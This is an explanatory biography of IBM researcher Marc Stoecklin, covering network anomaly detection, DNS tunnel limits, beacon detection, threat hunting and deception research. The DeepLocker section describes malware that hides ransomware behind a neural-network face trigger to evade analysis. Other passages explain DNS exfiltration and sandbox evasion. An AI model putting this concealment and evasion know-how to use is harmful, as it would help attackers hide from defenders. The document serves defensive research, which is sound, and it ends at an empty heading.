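# Marc Ph. Stoecklin: network security researcher at IBM Research

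## Education and doctoral research on network traffic anomalies

Marc Ph. Stoecklin is a computer scientist who heads security research at IBM's laboratory in Zurich. He studied at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and has worked at IBM Research since 2006. His early work was on detecting attacks and faults in computer network traffic. He later led a research group on threat detection in New York, and he now leads IBM Research's strategy for quantum-safe cryptography, encryption and signature methods that should withstand future quantum computers.

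The dates of his career come mostly from EPFL's *Quantum Readiness at Global Scale* (2025), which announced a lecture he gave there, and IBM Research's staff profile, *From Discovering Rock Patterns to Detecting Cyber Threats* (2015). IBM's undated author page, *Marc Ph. Stoecklin*, also lists a management post in New York. According to the profile, he was back in Zurich by 2015, so he seems to have moved to New York twice. Neither IBM nor EPFL gives a date for the second move, but it was probably between early 2015 and 2019.

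| Date | Degree or post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Internship at IBM Research for his master's thesis | EPFL |
| 2007 | Degree from EPFL | EPFL |
| 2011 | Doctorate from EPFL | EPFL |
| 2011 | Move to IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center, Yorktown Heights, New York | IBM Research |
| 2012 | Return to the Zurich laboratory | IBM Research |
| Summer 2014 | Manager of a global team in security analytics | IBM Research |
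| No date given | Manager of the Cognitive Cybersecurity Intelligence group at the T.J. Watson center | IBM |
| Since 2019 | Head of Security Research, IBM Research Europe, Zurich | EPFL |

Stoecklin did the research for his industrial doctorate at IBM in Zurich, and EPFL awarded the degree. The computer science bibliography dblp lists his thesis as *Traffic Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis on the Network Flow Level*. He had already published a paper of his own on outliers in the distributions of traffic features in 2006, the year of his internship.

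### Flow records and two kinds of detection

Computers exchange data in packets, small blocks that each carry the addresses of the sender and receiver. Each packet also carries port numbers, which indicate the service in use, such as 80 for ordinary web traffic, 22 for remote login by ssh, and 25 for mail. In *NetFlow Based Framework for Identifying Anomalous End User Nodes*, Vaarandi and Pihelgas describe how NetFlow, a protocol from the equipment maker Cisco, groups packets into flows. Packets belong to the same flow if they share a source address, source port, destination address, destination port and transport protocol. A router or switch keeps a running record of each flow, with its start and end times and its counts of packets and bytes. The device sends the record to a collector when the connection closes, when no packet has arrived for a set time (60 seconds, for example), or when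 its memory fills up.

Like an itemized telephone bill, a flow record shows who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Researchers turned to such records largely for speed. As Sperotto, Schaffrath and colleagues explain in *An Overview of IP Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, the older approach was to inspect the contents of every packet, which is hard to do on fast links. However, an attack that lies wholly in the contents and leaves the counts and addresses looking ordinary will not show up in a flow record.

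Signature-based detection compares traffic with patterns of known attacks, so when it raises an alarm, the administrator knows at once which pattern matched. It fails on attacks that nobody has catalogued, such as zero-day exploits, which use a software flaw before its maker has a fix. Behavior-based detection learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. In 2015, Stoecklin described his team's work to IBM Research in these terms, as a search for "the unknown and unexpected, like an irregular heartbeat".

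In an IBM patent application, *Methods, Systems and Computer Program Products for Detecting Flow-Level Network Traffic Anomalies*, Hurley, Kind and Stoecklin (2009) state that the behavior-based approach assumes that anomalies are rare and that an anomaly changes some characteristic of the network's behavior. Either assumption can fail if an intruder was already active while the system was learning or keeps within the usual traffic volumes. Alarms can also be ambiguous, since an anomaly may be an attack or a broken server, and legitimate changes can look much the same. Because no explicit rule lies behind an alarm, it gives little idea of the cause. Stoecklin's thesis addresses both missed intrusions and ambiguous alarms, first for the network as a whole and then for the individual machines on it.

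### Several normal modes, two layers of scoring

A network has more than one normal state. A mail server may handle a few dozen connections in five minutes at night and several hundred in the morning, and an average of the two would match neither period. The method in the first part of the thesis therefore learns a set of normal levels, or behavior modes. The patent application, which IBM filed in March 2008, describes the procedure.

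It distinguishes traffic features from their components. For example, "service port" is a feature, and ports 80 and 22 are two of its components. For each feature, the system counts the flows in every component over a fixed period, which is five minutes in the application's illustrations. The list of counts, h = (h₁, …, hₙ), is a flow-count histogram.

In the learning phase, the system gathers many such histograms and then examines each component separately. For port 22, for example, it searches all the counts observed over the period for levels that recur. A clustering algorithm scans the counts from lowest to highest and groups those that lie close together. Each group becomes a mode with two parameters, a mean and a scaling factor for the spread around it. Hurley and colleagues typically found between one and ten modes per component. They chose an algorithm that tolerates stray observations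 because training traffic entirely free of anomalies is impractical to obtain. The system then tests the modes on training data it had set aside and derives its alarm thresholds from the results.

The system detects anomalies in two layers. For each component i, it measures the distance dᵢ between the new count and the closest known mode, and raises an alarm if dᵢ exceeds that component's threshold Tᵢ. It then combines the distances for all the feature's components into one global distance, D = A(d₁, …, dₙ), where A is a summarizing function such as a sum, and compares D with a threshold for the whole feature.

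An example with invented numbers shows why both layers are useful. There are 200 service ports. Port 25, used for mail, has a night mode with mean 40 and spread 5, and a daytime mode with mean 200 and spread 20. Each of the other 199 ports has a single mode with mean 10 and spread 4. A port's distance is the gap between its count and the nearest mean, divided by the spread, and D is the sum of the distances. The alarm threshold is 4 for a single port and 150 for the feature. All four periods in the table are in the daytime.

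| Five-minute period (invented) | Port 25: flows, distance | Each other port: flows, distance | Global distance D | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | 210, 0.5 | 12, 0.5 | 100 | None |
| Infected machine sends spam | 320, 6.0 | 12, 0.5 | 105.5 | Port 25 only |
| Port scan | 206, 0.3 | 16, 1.5 | 298.8 | Feature only |
| Mail service partly fails at noon | 40, 0 | 12, 0.5 | 99.5 | None |

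The spam is obvious on port 25 but barely changes the total. A port scan, in which an attacker tries one port after another to see which ones respond, adds six flows to every port. That is too few to cross any single port's threshold, but together the extra flows add up to about three times the ordinary total.

As the last row shows, the method misses a daytime failure that lowers mail traffic to its night level, unless another feature reveals the failure. It picks the closest mode regardless of the hour and gives every mode the same weight, however often that mode occurred in training. The same design keeps daily rhythms, such as the evening drop in traffic, from setting off alarms.

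Much earlier work had first reduced each histogram to a single number, usually its entropy. Entropy is high when all ports carry similar shares of traffic and low when a few ports dominate, regardless of which ports those are. If ports 22 and 80 swapped their shares of traffic, the entropy would not change, although any administrator would want to know. Hurley and colleagues objected that summarizing this early discards information before the detector can use it. Their system also summarizes, in the global distance, but only after comparing every component with its own past.

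### The experiments of 2008 and 2009

Stoecklin published the two-layer method in 2008 with Jean-Yves Le Boudec, a professor at EPFL, and Andreas Kind, his co-inventor on the IBM application. They tested it on simulated and real network traces (stored recordings of traffic) and compared it with one entropy-based technique and one histogram-based technique. The method found true anomalies without raising the rate of false alarms. It also found some that were lost in the noise of the other techniques' output, as one would expect if those techniques averaged away small, local changes.

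A year later Kind, Stoecklin and Xenofontas Dimitropoulos published *Histogram-Based Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2009), which is partly a survey of design choices. They examined which traffic features are worth watching, how to build the histograms, which modeling and clustering algorithms to use, and how to measure a deviation. They tested on traces collected from networks, compared their detailed histogram models with earlier approaches, and concluded that the technique identified a wide range of anomalies. Dimitropoulos was a regular collaborator in these years, and dblp also lists papers by him, Stoecklin, Kind and Paul Hurley on sketches, which are compact summaries of data streams, and on how internet providers bill for traffic.

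In the 2008 method, each port has its own list of normal levels. The 2009 method, as Vaarandi and Pihelgas summarize it, groups similar histograms during training and then measures how far the current traffic lies from those groups. Grouping whole histograms preserves information about which levels occur together, which the port-by-port approach loses. Night-level mail traffic beside daytime web traffic would match no group, so in principle the 2009 method could detect the noon failure in the example. However, it would also have to learn each legitimate combination of levels, and there are far more combinations than levels.

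Vaarandi and Pihelgas call the 2009 method supervised, but Stoecklin and his co-authors describe the learning of modes in the two-layer method as unsupervised. In the patent application, at least, "unsupervised" means that nobody has to label examples of attacks or define normal traffic. Someone still has to choose a training period that is mostly clean, because otherwise the system would learn to treat an attack as normal.

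The abstracts of the two papers give no detection or false-alarm rates for these findings, only a ranking against other methods. Even an exact rate would have been hard to interpret, because computing the share of attacks that a detector catches requires knowing every attack in the data. Recordings of real traffic do not come with labels identifying the attacks, which researchers call ground truth, and test data with such labels were scarce. The most widely used labeled collection came from a 1999 evaluation by the US defense research agency DARPA and was nine years old when the two-layer paper appeared.

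Experimenters had a few imperfect ways around this problem. They could check the alarms by hand and count how many were genuine, but that left missed attacks uncounted. They could run several detectors on the same trace, as Stoecklin and his colleagues did, which shows what one method finds and another misses, but an anomaly that all of them miss still goes undetected. They could also use simulated traffic, which is fully labelled but may be tidier than real traffic. *FLAME*, by Brauckhoff, Wagner and May at ETH Zurich, presents a compromise, a tool that injects artificial anomalies into traffic traces so that the experimenter knows which ones the detector should find. However, the injected attacks are limited to those the experimenter thought of, and real background traffic may contain others that nobody has noticed, so an apparent false alarm might be correct.

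The 2008 and 2009 results are therefore good evidence that detailed models find anomalies that entropy measures miss, but weaker evidence of how many attacks they would catch in daily use.

### Histograms that adapt to the traffic

Keeping a separate model for each value is practical for 200 ports, but not for all 65,536 possible port numbers or the about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses. Values therefore have to be grouped into bins, and the second part of the thesis deals with how to group them.

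Bins of equal width are the simplest choice, but they suit traffic poorly. With 64 equal bins, the first covers ports 0 to 1023, so remote login, mail and web traffic share a bin while most of the other 63 stay nearly empty. The web traffic would hide a surge in remote logins. Hashing instead uses a formula to scatter values over a fixed number of counters. Vaarandi and Pihelgas use it in one of their own detectors, with 100,000 counters for the remote services that a machine contacts. Hashing spreads the values well, but those that share a counter are otherwise unrelated, so a person can't interpret a jump in a particular counter.

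Stoecklin's histograms have bins of variable width. As observations arrive, the method adjusts the bins so that each holds roughly the same number of observations, within a memory limit that the operator can set. A busy port gets a narrow bin, perhaps to itself, while thousands of rarely used ports share a wide one. Each bin covers consecutive values, so a person can describe it as a range, such as ports 5000 to 9000 or a block of adjacent addresses, which often belong to one organization.

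In the thesis's tests, these histograms followed the original distributions closely and kept more detail than traditional ones, which made anomaly detection more sensitive. The gain depends on where the traffic is, because bins that follow the bulk of the observations are coarse where traffic is sparse. An attacker who uses an obscure port may be active in one of those sparse regions.

### Profiles of individual machines

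However the bins are chosen, network-level detection can miss a change that is large for a single machine. Suppose a network produces 100,000 flows every five minutes, and that this total normally varies by a few thousand (these figures are also invented). If an infected laptop makes 12 extra connections, the increase is too small to notice in the total, even though it is large for a laptop that usually makes 30.

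In the third part of the thesis, Stoecklin therefore models each host, or individual machine, separately. The monitoring is passive, using only the connections the host already makes and sending nothing to it. An unsupervised method finds recurring properties of those connections and combines them into a profile. Three detectors then compare new activity with the profile. In Stoecklin's tests, they revealed several types of anomaly that did not appear in the network's aggregate statistics.

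This depends on machines behaving regularly, which Vaarandi and Pihelgas later measured in a different network. They followed 78 workstations for a month. The average machine contacted about 1,213 distinct remote services, counting each combination of address, port and protocol as one. Only about 52 of these appeared in at least half of the hours when the machine was active, yet they accounted for 69.9 percent of its flows. The pattern was stronger for port numbers alone, with about nine ports covering 96.6 percent of flows. A profile can therefore be short and still describe most of what a workstation does. False alarms are likely to come from the remaining 30 percent of flows, which are spread over more than a thousand rarely used services, because a first visit to a harmless website and a first contact with an attacker's server are both new.

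Stoecklin also found that the profiles stayed stable over time and were distinctive enough to identify a host from its traffic behavior alone. This is useful to defenders, for instance when a machine's address changes, but it also raises a privacy concern. Flow records contain no message contents, but if behavior alone can single out a machine, replacing the addresses with pseudonyms protects privacy less than an organization might assume.

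### Why an alert has to make sense to an administrator

Throughout his thesis, Stoecklin insists that detection results be interpretable, because an administrator who receives an alert needs some idea of what happened to choose a countermeasure or dismiss the alert as false. Unlike a signature, an anomaly score alone does not automatically provide this information.

The number of alerts makes this worse. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a detector that checks 200 ports in each makes 57,600 comparisons a day. If one comparison in a thousand raised a false alarm (an invented rate), the administrator would face about 58 false alarms a day from a single traffic feature. At an hour each, nobody could work through them. Vaarandi and Pihelgas point out that many detection methods can only raise an alarm about a machine or a part of the network, without showing which traffic caused it. They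 add that this information would significantly shorten the time an administrator needs to resolve an incident. If so, a detector with readable alerts could be more useful than a slightly more accurate one without them.

The two-layer method's calculation also helps explain its alarms. When one goes off, the administrator can look at the deviation vector, which lists the distance for every component. In the invented example, the spam would appear as a single spike at port 25 and the port scan as a low plateau across all 200 ports. The pattern suggests a cause but does not prove it, since a misconfigured mailing list can produce the same spike as spam.

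Readable alerts also make the system easier to correct. Hurley and colleagues designed it so that an administrator who recognizes a false alarm can add the new traffic level as another mode of that component, without retraining the rest of the system. If the administrator mistakes a real attack for a false alarm, however, the system will treat that attack as normal from then on.

While in Zurich, Stoecklin worked on IBM's AURORA project, which built a system for monitoring and visualizing network flows. He was responsible for its anomaly detection and user interface. According to his employer, IBM Research, other parts of the company later commercialized the system, and Stoecklin recalled that IBM sold it to clients worldwide. IBM Research does not specify which of the thesis's methods the product contained.

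## Threat detection research at the T.J. Watson center

Stoecklin managed the Cognitive Cybersecurity Intelligence group at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. In the late 2010s, IBM used the term "cognitive security" for applying AI to security work. According to IBM, he also led the company's worldwide research in this area. The research included threat detection, AI advisers for security staff, malware analysis and cyber deception (misleading attackers with false systems, files or signals).

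The research in this section dates from 2013 to 2020, and Stoecklin spent part of that time in Zurich. He was back in Yorktown Heights by August 2018, according to the speaker biographies for Kirat and Jang's *DeepLocker* (2018), a conference talk on AI-powered malware.

### Watson for Cyber Security and QRadar Advisor

Stoecklin's employer, IBM, calls him "the research lead behind" two commercial products, Watson for Cyber Security and QRadar Advisor with Watson, but its account does not specify what he or his group contributed to either.

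QRadar is IBM's system for gathering a company's security logs and alerts in one place. Watson for Cyber Security extracted information about threats from text written for people, such as blogs, bulletins and research reports. QRadar Advisor with Watson connected the two. When QRadar reported an incident, the Advisor searched Watson's collection for the addresses and files involved and showed the analyst which known threats they might belong to.

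IBM's sales brochure *Arm security analysts with the power of cognitive security* explains why a company might want this. IBM's average monitored client had more than 54 million security events in 2016. Companies spent $1.3 million and 21,000 hours a year on false alarms, roughly the working time of ten full-time employees. More than a million security bulletins, threat reports and news articles also appeared each year. These figures describe the problem IBM was selling a product to solve, but don't measure how well the product solved it.

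### The main collaborators

By May 2024, dblp listed 14 papers that Stoecklin had written with Jiyong Jang, 13 with Xin Hu, 10 with Douglas Schales and 4 with Dhilung Kirat. The counts overlap because Jang, Hu, Schales and Stoecklin wrote six of these papers together.

Jang and Kirat were both research scientists in Stoecklin's group in 2018, according to their biographies. Jang has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon University and worked mainly on software and network security. Kirat has a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and specialized in malware analysis. Hu was first author of several of the team's papers on finding infected machines and ranking the risk they posed. Schales was first author of a 2015 paper on FCCE, a distributed database for security records. The group later used FCCE for threat hunting.

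### Hidden messages in name lookups

The first of three larger studies concerns traffic to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's name lookup service, which almost every company has to allow. A computer uses DNS to look up a website's numerical address before contacting it. If the company's own DNS server does not have the address, it forwards the query to the name server responsible for that domain. An intruder who controls attacker.com therefore receives every forwarded query for a name ending in attacker.com. An infected machine inside the company can write stolen data into those names, and the company's own server will deliver it to the intruder. Security specialists call this a DNS tunnel.

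*Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to limit how much data could leave through DNS lookups. The method calculates the most information that a machine's lookups could contain, and flags a domain when that amount exceeds a limit the company can choose. It can't catch every hidden message, because a machine that looks up www.attacker.com on some days and mail.attacker.com on others sends one bit a day and looks ordinary.

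Simpler rules did not work. Ordinary services such as Spotify and the antivirus company Sophos also use the kind of long, scrambled names that look suspicious. On one day in 2011, computers at a national research laboratory looked up names of at least 100 characters 76,523 times. Counting the characters that each machine sent to each domain produced 200 times as many alerts as the paper's own method at the same limit.

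Their method relies on lossless compression, which shrinks data in such a way that the original can be fully recovered. If a day's lookups compress to 3,000 bytes, they cannot have carried more than 3,000 bytes of information, whatever code the intruder used. For each machine and domain, the method extracts three sequences from the day's lookups: the names, the times between lookups, and the record types, which indicate the kind of information requested. An intruder could hide data in any of them. The upper limit on the information sent is

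B = b(names) + b(times) + b(types), where b = min{c(A), c(D) + c(I)}.

Here A is the full sequence, D is a list of its distinct values, and I records the order in which those values appear. The function c gives the smallest output of three standard compression programs. Splitting a sequence into D and I helps when a machine repeats a few names many times. Since every version is a safe upper limit, the method can take the lowest.

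Compressing everything would take too much computing, so a series of filters is applied first. The table shows one day's data from an industrial research laboratory, starting with 45 million lookups under about 65,000 domains.

| Filter, in order | Lookups removed | Domains removed |
|---|---|---|
| Local server already has the answer, so nothing leaves the company | 41 million | 0 |
| Name is internal, belongs to a related organization or is invalid | 1.5 million | 41 |
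| Quick formula gives less information than the limit | 1.8 million | About 65,000 |
| Compression gives less than 4,096 bytes | 78,000 | 34 |
| An analyst has already inspected the domain | 185,000 | 11 |

That left one domain, with 4,089 lookups, for an analyst to investigate. The quick formula accounts for most of the eliminations. For names, it is C + L·log₂(D)/8 bytes, where L is the number of lookups, D is now the number of distinct names, and C is the total length of those names. If a machine looks up two names, with 20 characters between them, 100 times in a day, it can send at most 20 + 100/8 = 32.5 bytes through the names. Similar formulas cover types and times.

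The researchers first tested the method on tunnels they ran themselves, including three kinds for which they knew of no existing tool. Its estimates were 5 to 11 percent above the true amount of data. They then applied it to 230 billion lookups from six sources in the United States and China, one of which covered seven and a half years. It found 59 confirmed tunnels.

Few of these look like the data theft that motivated the study. Two belonged to staff at the national laboratory, who had set them up to get free internet access at paid Wi-Fi hotspots. The other 57 were in a huge feed of traffic from many networks, mostly that of one large American internet provider. Of those, 42 belonged to a product for evading censorship, 10 were linked to a company offering free Wi-Fi, and 5 had no known purpose. These counts exclude malware, some of which the method also flagged, including two domains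 at each of the two research laboratories.

The workload was low where the records identified individual machines. In a typical week, the method flagged 2.0 new domains at the industrial laboratory, 1.1 at the national laboratory and 0.15 at a supercomputer center. Nearly all were harmless or the result of misconfigured software, but 14 domains at the first site and 27 at the second remained unexplained. Lowering the limit from 4,096 to 256 bytes a day would increase the number of domains to inspect about 50-fold.

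Paxson and colleagues describe the method as free from false negatives, but this applies only when the data that one machine sends to one domain exceeds the limit of 4,096 bytes. They acknowledge that an intruder could rent several domains or infect several machines to keep each stream below the limit. An intruder could also imitate a harmless service well enough to fool the analyst. The method does not measure data coming in through DNS replies.

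Stoecklin was one of five IBM researchers among the ten authors. The names after Paxson's are in alphabetical order, so Stoecklin's position doesn't indicate how much he contributed. An IBM research award, the US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation helped fund the study.

### Finding machines that call home

Malware often contacts the attacker's server at regular intervals to get instructions. This is called beaconing, and it can be hard to spot even when each contact is visible. If a program makes contact only once a day, a detector needs weeks of records to find the pattern. Legitimate programs also beacon, for example when they check for updates.

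Hu, Jang and colleagues (2016) developed BAYWATCH, an eight-step filter that removes legitimate beaconing and leaves suspicious cases for investigation. They tested it on more than 30 billion records from a company's web proxy, the server through which employees' web traffic passes. The records covered five months and more than 130,000 devices.

Five of the seven authors had already applied for a patent on a closely related method, which the US patent office granted as Hu, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Detection of Beaconing Behavior in Network Traffic*. The inventors were Hu, Jang, Schales, Stoecklin and Ting Wang. The patent places Stoecklin in Switzerland and the other four in New York State, so the team was probably working across the Atlantic when it applied in March 2015. The patent divides the procedure into five stages, which do not necessarily correspond to the paper's eight steps:

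1. The system extracts the source, destination and time of each contact. It discards contacts with sources or destinations on a list of known safe ones and calculates the intervals between the rest.
2. It converts these records to coarser time scales, for instance from one-second to one-minute slots, and joins days into weeks or months. This makes slow beacons practical to find.
3. It searches each source and destination pair for repeating patterns.
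4. It ranks the results, using the regularity of the intervals, the popularity of the destination within the organization and the wording of its domain name.
5. An administrator reviews the ranking and decides whether to isolate a machine or block a domain.

In the third stage, a Fourier transform breaks the record of contacts into frequencies and measures the strength of each. Even random contacts produce some weak frequencies, so the system shuffles the contact times and measures the strongest frequency that remains. It keeps only the frequencies in the real record that are stronger than that one.

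It then checks each remaining candidate by autocorrelation, which compares the record with a copy of itself shifted in time. If a machine calls a server every ten minutes, the calls line up when the copy is shifted by ten minutes but not when it is shifted by seven. A few missed calls weaken the match without destroying it. According to Hu and colleagues, earlier tools often assumed strict regularity, which real machines rarely show because people switch them off and move them between networks. Some malware also alternates between bursts of contact and long silences, so the system can detect several rhythms at once.

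BAYWATCH misses malware that communicates through a service on the safe list, which the first stage filters out, and malware that waits for truly random intervals, which has no rhythm to find. Hu and colleagues report that BAYWATCH "reliably exposes malicious beaconing behavior" that other tools may miss, but their abstract gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The test shows that the method can handle a very large company's traffic. It is harder to say how many infected machines it would find there, because of the same lack of ground truth that limited Stoecklin's doctoral experiments.

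### Threat hunting on a graph of system events

DNS limits and beacon detection each target a type of behavior chosen in advance. In threat hunting, an analyst forms a theory about what an intruder may have done, searches the records for evidence, and revises the theory. In *Threat Intelligence Computing*, Shu, Araujo and colleagues (2018) aimed to speed this up by putting all the records into one graph and giving hunters a programming language, τ-calculus, for searching it.

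The graph has four parts, ⟨T, V, L, Λ⟩. T is the set of entities, such as files, running programs and network connections, each with a start and end time. V is the set of events, each linking two entities at a particular moment, such as a program reading a file. L is a set of labels, such as "sensitive", and Λ records which labels apply to which entities and events.

An attack is then a part of the graph, and a hunter can find it by describing its pattern of connections. For example, a data leak might be a path of no more than ten steps from a sensitive file to a network connection. When a hunter traces an attack backward, each step must have happened before the step it led to. Hunters can save a pattern and use it inside a larger one, or run it on another company's graph.

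In 2017, the group used the system in a two-week DARPA competition. An attacking team broke into computers running Windows, Linux, FreeBSD and Android, using tools and malware that the defenders had not seen. Other research teams supplied live records of everything the computers did, tens of millions a day. Two IBM research scientists, newly trained in the language, hunted for the attacks.

In one case on the FreeBSD machine, a routine search found that someone had opened the system's user database in a text editor. The hunter traced the editor's later activity and saw that it had written a new file, passwd.txt. Nothing happened to that file for several hours, but the hunter kept it on a watch list. The next day, another search traced the file's data to a web server program, and the hunter concluded that the data had left the machine.

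The automatic leak detector had missed this because the monitoring data lacked some links in the chain. The hunter filled the gap by identifying the web program from its name. The attacking team later confirmed the theft, which exploited a flaw in a download script.

On Windows, a short program searched for one process inserting code into another, a common malware technique. It found 17 cases over the two weeks, before the hunters excluded programs they knew to be harmless. The attacking team confirmed three as its own. On Linux, the hunters established in less than half an hour that a supposed text editor, downloaded through a web browser, was malware. It had contacted an outside server and run commands to identify the user and the network.

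The defenders detected 67.5 percent of the attack plots overall, which Shu and colleagues say put them in the lead. The attacking team calculated the score, so it is more independent than a developer's own test. However, Shu and colleagues note that it measures monitoring and detection together, and that several other teams did the monitoring. They also thank outside researchers for helping with detection. No second group of hunters worked on the same records with ordinary tools, so the score cannot show how much the language contributed.

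In a separate DARPA demonstration, a server asked the system whether to block particular network requests, for instance based on which user had started them. The system answered all 26 questions correctly, although the researchers left out questions with faulty data. It was fast enough for live work, taking about half a second on average to retrieve an hour's events from one computer, or around 100,000 events.

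The main weakness, which appeared on the FreeBSD machine, is that a search cannot follow a link that nobody recorded, and complete records are expensive to collect and store. The researchers left a systematic way of handling missing data to future work. Their method also depends on skilled people, since the hunter had to know which file names looked sensitive.

### Deception and watermarking

The group also tried to make attackers' observations unreliable. A traditional tool for this is the honeypot, a decoy computer with no legitimate use, so anyone who connects to it is suspect. An intruder who recognizes the decoy can avoid it.

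In March 2018, *Dressed up* (Stoecklin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presented endpoint service projection, a technique that uses false services as bait for attackers. The same four researchers described a broader version in *Cross-Stack Threat Sensing for Cyber Security and Resilience* (Araujo, Taylor and colleagues, 2018). They proposed placing traps inside the systems a company actually uses, from the network down to individual applications, so that an intruder would have to doubt everything, including the real machines.

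*Scarecrow* (2020), by Jialong Zhang, Zhongshu Gu and colleagues, makes ordinary users' computers look like the isolated test computers on which security companies study malware, so that the malware shuts itself down. To hinder this analysis, many malware authors make their programs check for signs of a test computer and stay inactive if they find any.

In the researchers' tests, Scarecrow deactivated 89.56 percent of the evasive malware samples, as well as variants of the ransomware WannaCry and Locky, with little or no effect on common legitimate software. It can't stop malware that doesn't check whether it is running on a test computer, but a malware author who removes those checks to get past Scarecrow also makes the malware easier to study. IBM received a US patent on the idea, *Deactivating evasive malware* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The same seven people, including Jang, Kirat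 and Stoecklin, wrote the paper and are the patent's inventors.

*Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (2018), which dblp credits to Zhang, Gu, Jang, Stoecklin and three others, deals with protecting AI itself. A trained neural network can be expensive to produce and easy to copy, and its owner may later need to prove where a copy came from. Watermarking usually involves training the network to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. If a competitor's network gives the same answers, it is probably a copy, because a network trained independently would be unlikely to give them.

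## DeepLocker and his public warnings about attackers' use of AI

In 2018, Stoecklin's group also built its own attack, called DeepLocker. He presented it with Dhilung Kirat and Jiyong Jang on August 9 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. They had hidden a copy of the ransomware WannaCry in a video conferencing application. WannaCry, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, had paralyzed company networks around the world a year earlier. The application behaved normally until a neural network inside it recognized a particular person's face through the camera, which unlocked the ransomware.

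Kirat and Jang call DeepLocker a proof of concept in their abstract. It combined AI and malware techniques that were already in use separately. Menn (2018) reported for Reuters, in *New genre of artificial intelligence programs take computer hacking to another level*, that the team worked from publicly available photos of a sample target.

### How the target stayed hidden

Malware that attacks only chosen victims needs a way to recognize them. It usually uses a rule in its code, such as "attack if the computer has this user name", which a skilled analyst can find. The Stuxnet worm, for example, attacked only certain industrial control systems from one manufacturer. It spread beyond its target, and analysts eventually worked out which systems it was built to attack.

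DeepLocker replaces the rule with a neural network, which recognizes its target using many numerical settings that a person cannot interpret by reading them. The ransomware is present only in encrypted form, and the network produces the key only when it recognizes the target. In a post on IBM's website, Stoecklin explained that an analyst who has the file still does not know what kind of target the network is trained to recognize (such as a face, a voice or a location), which face or voice it is, or what the hidden program will do.

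Running the file on an isolated test computer doesn't help much either. The target is never in front of that computer, so the analyst sees an ordinary video conferencing application. Even if the analyst knew that the trigger was a face, trying every possible face would be impractical.

Two of the group's other methods would probably have missed DeepLocker as well. In eWEEK's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat*, Stoecklin said the malware was entirely self-contained. It did not have to contact a server for instructions, so a beaconing detector would have had nothing to find before the attack began. Scarecrow, the group's tool for imitating a test computer, works on malware that avoids such computers, but DeepLocker waits for its target on any computer.

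### The argument for building it

In a post IBM published on August 8, the day before the talk, Stoecklin traced about 30 years of malware evasion. Early viruses changed their own code to escape pattern matching, malware of the 1990s was encrypted, and malware of the 2000s checked for test computers. Defenders countered each technique, but only after attackers had begun using it. Stoecklin wanted defenders to start earlier, and compared the work to examining a virus to make a vaccine.

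He reasoned that it was "only a matter of time" before attackers combined AI tools with malware techniques, because both were public. He wrote that nobody had yet seen this class of malware in use, but that he would not be surprised if attackers were already deploying it. He told Menn that "we will see it two or three years from now", which meant 2020 or 2021.

The demonstration supports the first part of this argument well. US and Israeli intelligence agencies built Stuxnet, but a small research team built DeepLocker with open-source AI tools, so precise targeting no longer required a government's resources.

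The DeepLocker demonstration shows that such an attack is feasible, but it is weaker support for the forecast because it can't show how often attackers use the method or whether they would prefer it to others. Adoption also depends on need, and most ransomware gangs want many victims, not one. Stoecklin compared DeepLocker to a sniper and ordinary malware to "spray and pray". The technique would suit spies and saboteurs better than most criminals, though spies and saboteurs may have simpler ways of staying hidden.

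The abstract of the talk describes the disguised ransomware as undetected by antivirus engines and test computers, but does not name the products or give their number. Neither the abstract nor the post gives an error rate for the face recognition, although a missed match would make the attack fail and a false match would release the ransomware on the wrong person. The victim also has to install the application. When SecurityWeek asked about delivery, IBM pointed to CCleaner, a popular maintenance program that attackers had infected and millions of people had downloaded.

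Stoecklin proposed four kinds of defense in the post:

- using AI in detectors, because attackers can learn fixed rules and avoid them
- using automated reasoning to help security teams get through more work
- deceiving AI-powered malware so that it goes astray or shuts down
- monitoring how applications behave across many users' devices, and flagging unexpected actions by a new one

The last of these resembles the host profiles in his doctoral thesis. An application that acts normally on a million computers and starts encrypting files on one would stand out, but only once the attack had begun. Stoecklin did not report testing any of the four defenses against DeepLocker.

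### Press coverage and criticism

Some of the coverage went further than IBM had. On the day of the talk, the website Security Affairs ran a headline saying that AI-powered malware was "already among us". Menn wrote that a "nightmare scenario" for computer security might already have arrived, though he added that nobody had yet reported catching malware that clearly relied on AI. He suggested that such programs might be too good to catch, which is possible but makes the warning hard to disprove.

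The most detailed criticism came from the German antivirus company G DATA, in *Deeplocker: Interesting, but not yet a threat* (2018). Its spokesman Ralf Benzmüller pointed out that hiding the trigger does not change what the ransomware does once it starts. A security program that watches for sudden mass encryption would stop WannaCry whether or not a neural network had released it. G DATA sells such a program, but the argument is sound for ransomware, which has to make itself obvious. It is less convincing for a program that quietly copies a few documents.

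Stoecklin held a similar view, and his post recommended watching for unexpected behavior. eWEEK listed behavior-based detection among the defenses against DeepLocker. The value of detecting the attack so late remained in dispute. Until the target appears, there is no malicious behavior to detect, so the program can spread widely without anyone learning that it exists.

Benzmüller also suggested that defenders could look for programs that call on machine-learning software. But Kirat told eWEEK that many legitimate applications already included machine-learning models, so one more would not look out of place. This point has probably become stronger since 2018, as AI features have spread to more software.

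Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, objected to the broader alarm. He told SecurityWeek that AI would not invent substantially new hacking techniques, that existing defenses could deal with the attacks it produced, and that he saw "absolutely no reason for panic". DeepLocker's novelty was concealment, and Stoecklin had not claimed that it broke into computers in a new way. He described his aim as raising awareness. Neither critic objected to IBM's decision to publish, and G DATA called it laudable.

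Some IBM staff were later skeptical too. In an article for the company, probably from 2024, Kosinski interviewed members of X-Force, IBM's threat intelligence and security testing organization. One of them, Ruben Boonen, had seen no demonstration of AI achieving something that "was not possible without it". His colleague Golo Mühr expected AI to become common in malware only after it was common in ordinary software, because malware developers also want a return on their investment. The article does not discuss DeepLocker, and its examples are programs that use language models.

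### What attackers have done since

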